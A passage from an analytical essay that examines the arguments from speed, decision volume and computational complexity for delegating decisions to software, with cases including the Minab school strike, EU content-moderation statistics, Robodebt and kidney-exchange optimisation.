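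One case cannot prove that a person must stay in the loop, although Petrov's judgment is often cited as proof. Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, another officer might have passed it on, and software with a rule to wait for radar would have reached the same answer. The better lesson is that Petrov had time to compare the satellite report with other evidence, because the supposed missiles were still many minutes away. Sandberg points out that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only about 5 between Islamabad and Delhi.

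Physics sets a missile's flight time, but the deadline for responding depends on policy. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has to decide before the incoming ones land, while one whose weapons would survive can wait to see whether there are any explosions. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and announced in 1998, without needing any rival's agreement, that they were at several days' notice to fire. A state with vulnerable missiles and a neighbor five minutes away cannot quickly adopt the same policy, but even it might need to build weapons that can survive an attack before it builds software that can launch them.

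False alarms also arise when there is no apparent missile attack. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report from the spring of 2026 that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and the US military had already begun planning a response. Analysts have far longer to check a ship's cargo than to verify a missile warning.

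### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that, according to intelligence officers, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

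If the officers' account is right, no physical constraint required the 20-second reviews. Fifty officers could review 37,000 names for 20 minutes each in about a month of eight-hour days. Some targets are fleeting, because a person who is at home tonight may be gone tomorrow, but analysts can investigate beforehand whether that person is a militant.

The American strikes on Iran are an even clearer case, because many of the targets were buildings. When the war began on February 28, 2026, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners select and rank targets. Two of the missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed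 an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed separating walls by 2017 and a soccer pitch by 2018, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalize targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff relied on it too heavily, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence.

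Other accounts give AI a smaller role or none. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that analysts had failed to notice the changes or to enter them in the database, and that AI might have caught the error. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that the main problem was that the school was close to a military site. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive,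 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States "does not target civilians", and the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing. Cooper said that humans kept final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the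 Minab school strike* reports. At the UN Security Council in November, Iran's representative Gholamhossein Darzi accused the United States of using Maven and Claude to choose targets. He said that neither technology nor private companies could shield the country from accountability, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026).

These accounts agree that the database was wrong but differ on why nobody caught the error. None of the reporting establishes that software chose the school by itself. The Pentagon has not yet published its findings, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. Three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). If they are right, the alerts that some staff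 reportedly missed were in the targeting software.

None of the proposed causes was a deadline set by Iran. The school could not move, and Washington chose the day of the attack. Commanders had a military reason to strike many targets at once, since they hoped to paralyze Iran's forces before Iran could respond. That explains why the missiles had to arrive together, but not why anyone had to finish checking the targets in a few days. Planners could have checked a building on a long-standing list months earlier, or left it out of the first day's strikes.

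Staff cuts added to the pressure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Ten people each working two 12-hour days could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could spend less than a minute and a half. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, and officials told the Los Angeles Times it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

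Maven's speed could have made more checking possible. If software prepares a list in minutes instead of hours, analysts can use the hours saved to compare old and new satellite images. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. But commanders can also use the time saved to hit more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. US forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, but the war was still going on nine months after it began.

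### Slowing down alone and by agreement

A government can slow down on its own if it set the deadline itself, as in the Minab case, or if its forces can survive a first strike, as Britain's submarines are meant to. A stock exchange can pause its own trading, and a regulator can impose the same pause on every exchange in the country. Slowing down alone is much harder for a state whose rival would use the extra minutes to destroy its forces, an outcome that gives the state a payoff of 1 in the payoff table.

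Governments have made slow progress on weapons agreements. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the statement bound neither country. For other weapons, governments have discussed autonomous systems for more than a decade. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the common definition of these as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated.

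On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on such weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that the conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might focus on what it lacked. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

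States that resist binding rules can argue, as the payoff table shows, that a treaty only one side obeys leaves that side slower. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and a software update can quickly change whether it does. Rules about what a weapon may attack are somewhat easier to check, because the results are visible afterwards. The ICRC wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and limit them to military objectives. A warship could still use them to shoot down incoming missiles, which is where the argument from speed is strongest.

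A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike on Minab, because people approved the target. The United States can give its own analysts more time without any other country's consent.

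## Magnitude: many small decisions and a few very large ones

The argument from magnitude applies to cases like online advertising, where a company has time to make any one decision but not the millions it faces. A missile attack is different because it can leave a ship's crew too little time for even one decision. Magnitude can mean either *volume*, the number of decisions somebody has to make, or *stakes*, how much depends on one of them.

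Freedman and colleagues have in mind a large number of decisions, each too minor to bother a person with but important in total. Both conditions are necessary. A decision that mattered a good deal on its own would be worth bringing to a person, and nobody would need to care how the software chose if the total did not matter.

Conitzer adds that the best decision about a sensitive advertisement may depend on details about the user. An advertisement for a diet plan is harmless to most people but may harm someone recovering from an eating disorder. A manager therefore cannot make a single decision that works well for everyone.

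### Why slight effects count

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an effect too small to notice can still matter morally, and he listed the opposite view among his "mistakes in moral mathematics". *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) sets out the main example. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. Other soldiers have a pint of water each, which they can pour into a cart for the wounded to share equally. One pint gives each wounded man an extra thousandth of a pint, and he cannot feel the difference.

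Suppose the cart already holds 100 pints, a tenth of a pint for each man, and soldiers add 900 more one at a time. If pain could never ease by an amount too small to feel, each added pint would leave a man's pain at least as bad as before. After all 900, a man with a full pint to drink would be in at least as much pain as he was with a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so Parfit concludes that pain can lessen without the sufferer noticing.

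Shrader-Frechette agrees that such effects count but finds thirst and torture poor models for ordinary life, where most acts change somebody's *risk* of harm. Thinking in terms of risk also suits advertising better. Suppose a gambling advertisement has a one in 100,000 chance of setting off a relapse in each person who sees it. An employee would not think one showing worth a minute's thought, but if 50 million people see the advertisement, about 500 of them will relapse.

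Who bears the small harms also matters. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, imagines a thousand people who each press a button that gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims. If they all shock the same thousand victims, each victim suffers agony, but if every presser has different victims, a million people feel a slight annoyance. Each presser causes the same total pain in both cases, yet McMahan thinks the pressers in the first case act much more wrongly, because each adds to a very great harm to particular people.

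By the same reasoning, showing a gambling advertisement a thousand times to one addict is worse than showing it once to each of a thousand people. A reviewer who sees one showing at a time would treat the two cases alike. Automation has an advantage here because software can count how often each person has seen the advertisement, although a company may use that count to find the customers who cannot stop gambling.

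Philosophers disagree about whether to judge each small act by its own effects or by what a group does together. Parfit changed his mind, and in the draft *What We Together Do* (1988) he concluded that we never need to appeal to the combined effects. The dispute matters less when one company sets the rule behind all 50 million showings, because choosing that rule is a single act with a substantial effect, 500 relapses.

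### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a large online service faces 100 million decisions a day about what to show, hide or remove, and a person needs ten seconds for each. That is a billion seconds of work a day, or about 278,000 hours. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on decisions, the service needs about 40,000 reviewers every day. If each has two days off a week, it has to employ about 56,000.

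A very large company could pay for a staff this size. At an assumed $40,000 per reviewer, it would cost $2.2 billion a year. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024. So at ten seconds per decision, the premise about human limits is a claim about budgets. Conitzer treats saving money as a separate reason for automation and notes that it often overlaps with scale. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the company would still automate if reviewers cost nothing.

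A reviewer may recognize pornography in ten seconds but can rarely tell a threat from a joke that quickly. At five minutes per decision, the service would have to employ about 1.7 million people, costing $67 billion a year, or about 40% of Meta's revenue. The argument from volume is therefore much stronger when software is compared with careful human judgment. But the software must then meet a higher standard, because a company that rejects five-minute human review as too expensive cannot fairly defend software that does no better than a person deciding in ten seconds.

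### What platforms report in Europe

The European Union publishes the best public figures on volume. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send users a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict content, and the European Commission has collected these statements in a public database since September 2023. According to the database, 367 active platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements in the last 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms describe 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

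At ten seconds each, about 8,400 reviewers on duty could check all 21 million decisions. That is surprisingly few for 367 platforms, but the database records only decisions to restrict something. It omits the far larger number of decisions to leave a post online after software scans it, which can include leaving up a threat.

Many of the recorded decisions also have little moral content. According to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, an independent tabulation, a few marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Removing a listing can hurt a small seller, but people don't usually consider it a hard case in content moderation.

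The true automation rate is above 43% if platforms are still leaving automated actions out of the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that X recorded no automated actions there, although its separate transparency reports indicated some. Facebook and Instagram also recorded none, although their own reports described extensive fully automated moderation.

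Platforms also get many decisions wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts almost 50 million reversals in two years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* reports that users made 165 million internal appeals, of which 30% succeeded. That 30% can't be used as the overall error rate, because people appeal when they think they have a good case and have the energy to pursue it. The figures also don't show how many of the reversed decisions were made by software alone.

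### Whether anyone chose the volume

People working through an endless queue of cases do not give each one the attention that makes human judgment valuable. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, describes moderators who may spend only seconds on a complaint, often see a post without its context, and must work quickly because employers grade them on speed. Software has a fair chance of doing better than people working under these conditions.

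Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, makes the more ambitious claim that machines could restore the attention to individual circumstances that large institutions have lost. When a government builds an airport, for example, it may compensate the neighbors by a formula that treats a night nurse who sleeps during the day like everybody else on the street. Yaacov considers this loss of attention a moral loss in its own right and thinks an artificial reasoning system could weigh many such details for every household. The idea is attractive, but Yaacov offers only a design for such a system and reports no trial of one. The system would also need personal information about the people affected, so the airport authority would have to learn who works nights, and an advertising company would have to learn who has had an eating disorder.

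Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, accepts that large platforms increasingly need automation but thinks that judgments about value and offense should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be. The objection is partly technical. Gillespie cites a nudity detector that caught 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. In 2014 Twitter's head of trust and safety, Del Harvey, said the service handled about 500 million tweets a day and supposed that one in 100,000 posed some risk, which would be 5,000 a day. A detector with the same error rates would catch 4,700 of those and wrongly flag about 25 million harmless tweets.

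Software is much better now, and a language model can read a whole conversation and apply a written policy to it. But a detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless tweet in 10,000 would still raise 50,000 false alarms a day, ten for every risky tweet.

The objection also holds that scale is a choice, so a company that chose it cannot treat the resulting workload as unavoidable. Facebook began with Harvard students as volunteer moderators and made its first permanent hire for the job almost eighteen months after launching. In 2009, 150 of its 850 employees were moderating. The company then grew far beyond what such a team could handle. Gillespie says that nearly all platforms let users publish immediately and remove posts only afterwards, because they cannot check everything first. But nothing outside the industry required a service to take on a billion users before it could look after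 them. *Against Scale* (2020) criticizes "scale thinking" in Silicon Valley and proposes mutual aid, in which people organize to help one another, as an alternative.

Some evidence suggests that companies can reduce volume when they want to. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2020), Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández describes how WhatsApp cut the number of times a user could forward a message from twenty to five after false rumors and mob violence. The company said that this and related measures reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, though outside researchers could not check the figure. A company can also refuse all gambling advertisements, so that one decision by a person replaces millions by software.

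Such measures have drawbacks. If Twitter had checked 500 million tweets a day before publishing them, it would have needed about 200,000 reviewers on duty, and people filming a protest would have had to wait for approval. A ban on gambling advertisements is as blunt as the airport's compensation formula. The premise that there is no alternative is therefore quite plausible for an open service that hundreds of millions of people already use, but weak for a product that a company has not launched yet. The owners of Fling, an app that let people send pictures to strangers, could have started smaller. Ysabel Gerrard, another contributor to the article, describes how men used the app to harass women with sexual images, the full-time moderators could not keep up, and Apple removed it from its store.

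### When one rule decides every case

Delegating a million decisions to one program also leads to correlated errors. A flaw in the program causes the same error wherever it applies, whereas human reviewers make different errors on different days.

Let *n* be the number of cases, *p* the chance of a mistake in any one of them, and *r* the correlation between mistakes in any two cases. The expected number of errors is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that expectation, starts with a contribution of *p*(1 − *p*) from each case. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of cases then adds *r* times as much. Together these come to

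variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With a million cases and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 10,000 in every row of the table, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) varies greatly. The middle row assumes that each reviewer handles 2,520 cases, as many as fit into seven hours at ten seconds each, and that different reviewers err independently.

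| Who decides a million cases | Correlation between errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's errors are related | 0 | 100 |
| About 400 reviewers | 0.01 within one reviewer's cases | 510 |
| One program | 0.01 across all cases | 9,950 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 can matter. It is roughly the correlation produced by a program that has an even chance of making no errors or of being wrong in 2% of cases. The average error rate is still 1%, but the program will make either no errors or about 20,000. An office staffed to handle 10,000 complaints will be idle in the first case and overwhelmed in the second.

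The calculation slightly overstates software's disadvantage, because people's errors are correlated across an office too. If all 400 reviewers follow the same bad manual, they will make much the same errors, as a single program would. But with many separate reviewers, there is some chance that one of them will notice that the manual is wrong and complain.

Correlation also affects who is harmed. Gillespie contrasts a filter that occasionally mistakes a baby photo for pornography with one that systematically misreads black skin. The two might make the same number of errors, but the second treats a group of people unfairly. The same person can also be harmed at one company after another. Gillespie and colleagues note that smaller platforms hire the same outside firms, which use the same software and staff for all their clients, and that large platforms share a database of material that at least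 one of them has identified as terrorist propaganda. Someone banned by every service at once is much closer to being censored than someone who loses a single account.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses this problem. It notes that all copies of a model generation have the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which way of responding would be best for all of them together. If a thousand people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or careful, and a helpful answer does more good than harm. For a sufficiently dangerous request, refusing may be right even if only one sender in a million intends harm. This approach treats an answer as a policy,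 which is appropriate when everyone will get the same answer. But all the copies still follow the same policy, so if it is mistaken, the mistake reaches everyone.

Defenders of automation reasonably reply that a shared error can be fixed everywhere at once. A manager with 400 prejudiced reviewers has to find and retrain them one by one, and some will not change. An engineer can correct a program overnight, then run the corrected version on old cases to find the people the original wronged. This is a considerable advantage only if somebody notices the error and the organization admits it and can undo the harm.

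### What a clean sample proves

Conitzer proposes addressing the risks of scale by periodically reviewing a sample of the decisions, and more often if each decision matters more. Conitzer argues that this, if done well, naturally limits how badly things can go.

Suppose auditors at the service with 100 million daily decisions check 3,000 of them at random and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditors can therefore rule out only error rates above about 0.1%. An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 100,000 mistakes a day.

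An error-free sample of 300,000 decisions would lower the limit to 1,000 errors a day, and checking it would take about 120 reviewers at ten seconds per decision. So Conitzer is right about errors scattered at random, but concentrated errors are harder to catch. If 50,000 of the daily decisions were in a minority language and the software got half of them wrong, it would make 25,000 errors a day, all affecting one community. Yet a random sample of 3,000 would have a 47% chance of containing none of them. Auditors who deliberately drew just 20 decisions from that language would almost certainly find the problem, but they would have to suspect it first.

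Sampling also depends on reviewers recognizing mistakes. They may miss one because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with the software's verdict once they have seen it. They may also miss one because they apply the same rule as the software. Their review can then show whether the software followed the rule, but not whether the rule itself is wrong.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and bulk denials

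Australia ran into this difficulty with its Robodebt welfare scheme. Officials compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but when people did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided their annual income evenly over the year. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, and nothing while claiming benefits in the second half, would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. The student would then appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income and would get a bill for benefits claimed honestly.

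The software did this sum correctly every time, so an auditor who checked 3,000 debts against the averaging rule might have found no errors. The arithmetic was far simpler than anything usually called AI, but the scheme is relevant here because it settled cases without a person examining them and applied one mistaken rule to all of them.

Automation also created much of the volume. Under the earlier process, staff had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its peak, the automated process started about that many investigations a week, and it left recipients to find old payslips to prove the debt wrong. A federal court that approved a settlement in 2021 put the debts wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

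Robodebt is a fair test of the reply about repair. The government had records of the debts that relied on averaging, so it could cancel them and refund the money in bulk, which would have been much harder with 433,000 unrelated mistakes. But it took years to do this. From early in the scheme, tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases, and the government neither appealed nor changed the rule for everyone else. Refunds also could not undo the deaths of two young men who killed themselves while facing debts and whose mothers gave evidence to the royal commission.

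Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 its MiDAS system looked for discrepancies in claims, in part by spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. It sent questionnaires, sometimes to online accounts that people no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Penalties reached four times the sum in dispute. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that, according to a state review, 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had some part. The error rate was lower when people took part, though the state may have sent them different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud.

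American health insurers have used software to reject claims in bulk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the test or treatment, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive procedures, sped up payment, and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

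On paper this was not delegation, because a doctor approved each denial. But at 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Giving each claim five minutes would have occupied about 80 doctors for the two months, which a large insurer could have arranged. The workload does not seem beyond human capacity.

Insurers also can't rely on complaints to find their errors. A lawsuit filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed denials linked to a program that predicts how long they need care after leaving hospital, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. If the figures are right, the success rate is alarming, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. A random sample of denials would be a better measure, and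 Conitzer's advice would have been worth following in all of these cases.

The decisions in all these cases were numerous but not minor. An unemployed person accused of fraud can lose their home. Freedman and colleagues' second reason covers decisions too insignificant to bother a person with, so it never applied to these, however many there were.

### When a great deal depends on one decision

A one-off decision does not overload anyone, and the more that depends on it, the more human time it is worth. The volume of decisions therefore does not support the idea, sometimes implied, that the most important decisions should go to the most powerful computers.

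As a rough rule, human review is worth its cost when the reviewer's time costs less than the harm from a wrong decision, in dollars, multiplied by the software's error rate minus the person's. If a reviewer costs $20 an hour and is wrong one percentage point less often than the software, a ten-second review costs about 6 cents and is worthwhile when a mistake would do more than about $6 of harm. That threshold rises to about $170 for a five-minute review and $2,000 for an hour's review. A wrong decision about a single advertisement usually does less harm than the lowest threshold, but a false accusation of fraud is likely to do more than the highest.

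If the software is wrong less often than people, *d* is negative and the same formula favors delegation, more strongly as the stakes rise. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, has argued this about war. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* quotes her as saying that people have a horrible record of deciding who should live and die, and that computers might do much better. She may be right, but her argument depends on the machine being better at these decisions. High stakes multiply the difference between the two error rates but are not evidence of which is lower.

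Very large decisions also tend to make the difference between software and people hard to measure. A company can compare the two on a million advertisements within days. Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and a decision that comes up once a year cannot supply that many in a useful time. Simulations can help if their designers include the right situations.

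The size of the worst errors matters as well as the number of errors. Even if a machine decided as well as a person or better 99.99% of the time, there would be reason to hesitate to trust it, according to an article from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, because a sensible person's wrong decisions have limits that a machine's may lack. For example, two simple pricing programs once raised their prices in response to each other until a book about flies was listed at $23 million. Suppose a person is wrong once in 100 cases and does $10,000 of harm each time, while a machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases and does $10 million. The machine makes a hundredth as many mistakes, but its expected harm is $1,000 per decision, compared with $100 for the person.

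People also make catastrophic decisions, which weakens the claim that human error has natural limits, especially for people who command armies. But this isn't a reason to delegate high-stakes decisions to AI. The case for delegating them has to rest on speed, as when a missile is seconds away, or on computational complexity, as when choosing who receives a kidney requires searching more combinations than any committee could examine.

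## Computational complexity: the case of kidney exchange

Britain's kidney exchange matches donors to patients only four times a year, with a few hundred cases at most. It still needs a computer, because the cases depend on one another. A kidney given to one patient is unavailable to the others, so adding a few patients can multiply the possible combinations.

Machine ethicists also use "complexity" to mean unpredictable behavior. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticize the argument that machines are becoming too complicated for their makers to predict and therefore need moral reasoning of their own. They propose restricting where people use such machines instead. A program that plays Go may surprise its programmers with every move, but it cannot hurt anyone if it can only place stones on a board.

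That remedy does not reduce computational complexity, the amount of work a problem requires. A matching program that runs on an isolated computer has just as many combinations to search. Such a program can also be quite predictable. It follows a stated objective, and anyone can check that its answer breaks no rule.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work grows with the problem's size. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*³. For an input of size 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish *n*³ steps (one million) in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

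The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The question of whether a pool of patients and donors can produce at least 50 transplants is in NP, because a clerk with a proposed list can confirm that each donor suits each patient, that nobody appears twice and that the list has 50 entries. A "no" is harder to establish, since failing to find such a list doesn't prove that none exists.

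A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer to an NP-hard problem.

Proving that an answer is the best can take much more work than finding it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to prove that no shorter route existed.

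Whether P equals NP is still an open question. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), a page of posts from Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists it among the problems that AI had not solved by November 2026. AI has settled some related questions. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Fortnow points out that the new method does not speed up other NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Neither result provides a fast method for kidney exchanges.

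However, NP-hardness is a poor guide to what people can do. Sorting ten million names takes polynomial time, yet no clerk would finish it, while a person can solve a four-pair kidney exchange on paper. NP-hardness also does not mean that computers must fail. Fortnow remarks that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would need a proof of P = NP to solve. In kidney exchange, the premise about human limits depends on the size of the pool, and the premise about machine ability depends on how well software handles the pools that occur in practice.

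### From pairs to an integer program

Many patients with kidney disease have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. If patient A's donor is compatible with patient B, and patient B's donor is compatible with patient A, surgeons can carry out both transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017) notes that patients outside the exchange also benefit, because the waiting list for kidneys from dead donors gets shorter. That list had over 100,000 Americans on it at the start of 2016.

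To organize many such trades, a program first builds a compatibility graph. Each point is a patient and the donor who entered with them, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A cycle is a loop of arrows in which every pair gives one kidney and receives one.

Surgeons have to perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney, and another pair would have given up a kidney without receiving one. A three-way cycle requires six simultaneous operations, so most exchanges limit cycles to two, three or four pairs.

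A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without having a patient in the pool. The recipient's partner then gives to the next patient, and so on. Chains can be longer than cycles because the operations don't all have to happen at the same time. If someone backs out, the next patient doesn't get the expected kidney but still has a donor to trade. Freedman and colleagues describe how programs handle cycles and chains together by giving each altruist an imaginary patient who is compatible with every donor and needs no kidney.

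The program then lists the permitted cycles and chains and assigns each a variable *x*, which is 1 if the exchange uses it and 0 if not. It also gives each a weight *w*, which may simply be the number of transplants. The program looks for the values that

maximize the sum of *wx* over all cycles and chains,

provided that no pair belongs to more than one that it uses. Mathematicians call this an integer program, because the variables must be whole numbers. The sum is the objective function, the formula that scores each possible outcome.

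### Four pairs on paper

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the problem with four pairs. Based on blood type alone, type O donors can give to anyone, A and B donors can give to their own type and to AB, and AB donors can give only to AB.

| Pair | Patient | Donor | Patients the donor can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | O | A | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | A | AB | 1 |
| 4 | O | AB | 1 |

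Donor 1's blood type would suit patient 1, so something else must rule that transplant out, such as the patient's antibodies.

Pair 1 can swap with pair 2, with pair 3 or with pair 4. There is also one three-way cycle, in which donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3 and donor 3 to patient 1. If *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the three swaps and *d* for the three-way cycle, the program is to

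maximize 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* + 3*d*,

provided that *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* is at most 1,

because every option uses donor 1, who has only one kidney to give. The answer is *d* = 1. Three patients receive kidneys and patient 4 goes without.

Now suppose the hospital can manage only two-way swaps. Each of the three possible swaps produces two transplants, and patient 1 gets a kidney in all of them. The other kidney could go to patient 2, 3 or 4. If nobody has specified how to break the tie, the result depends on details of the software, perhaps the order in which a clerk entered the names, which is no reason to give a kidney to one patient rather than another.

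Weights could also reverse the original answer. If a programmer gave patient 4 a weight of 2.5 and everyone else a weight of 1, the swap between pairs 1 and 4 would score 3.5 and beat the three-way cycle, which scores 3. The exchange would then perform two transplants instead of three to favor patient 4.

### Why three-way cycles are harder

If only two-way swaps are allowed, the problem is in P. If we draw a line between every two pairs that can swap, the task is to choose as many lines as possible without using any pair twice. The mathematician Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time method for this in 1965. For example, if pairs B and C are set to swap, but A could swap with B and D with C, then replacing the first swap with the other two gives two swaps instead of one. Edmonds's method keeps looking for improvements of this kind, sometimes by rearranging many more swaps at once. When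 none remains, the number of swaps is provably the largest possible.

Nobody knows a similar test for three-way cycles. Adding one more transplant may require breaking up cycles throughout the pool, and a series of small improvements can stop short of the maximum. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved the problem NP-hard for any limit on cycle length of three or more. They started from a puzzle already known to be as hard as anything in NP. In one version, there are equal numbers of pilots, planes and routes, and a list of acceptable trios. The puzzle is to decide whether some set of those trios uses every pilot, plane and route exactly once. They showed how to translate any such puzzle into a pool of kidney patients who can all receive transplants only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for kidney exchange would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

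The problem becomes easy again if cycles can have any length. A program then only has to match donors to patients one to one, treating a donor matched to their own patient as not taking part, and the matches automatically form cycles. The difficulty therefore comes from the limit on cycle length, which exists because surgeons can manage three transplants at once but not forty.

An exchange could avoid the computational difficulty by allowing only two-way swaps, which is relevant to the premise that there is no alternative. But in the four-pair example, that would mean two transplants instead of three. Freedman reports that raising the limit from two to three allows many more transplants, while raising it further seems to add little. Few people would accept fewer transplants just to make the computation easier.

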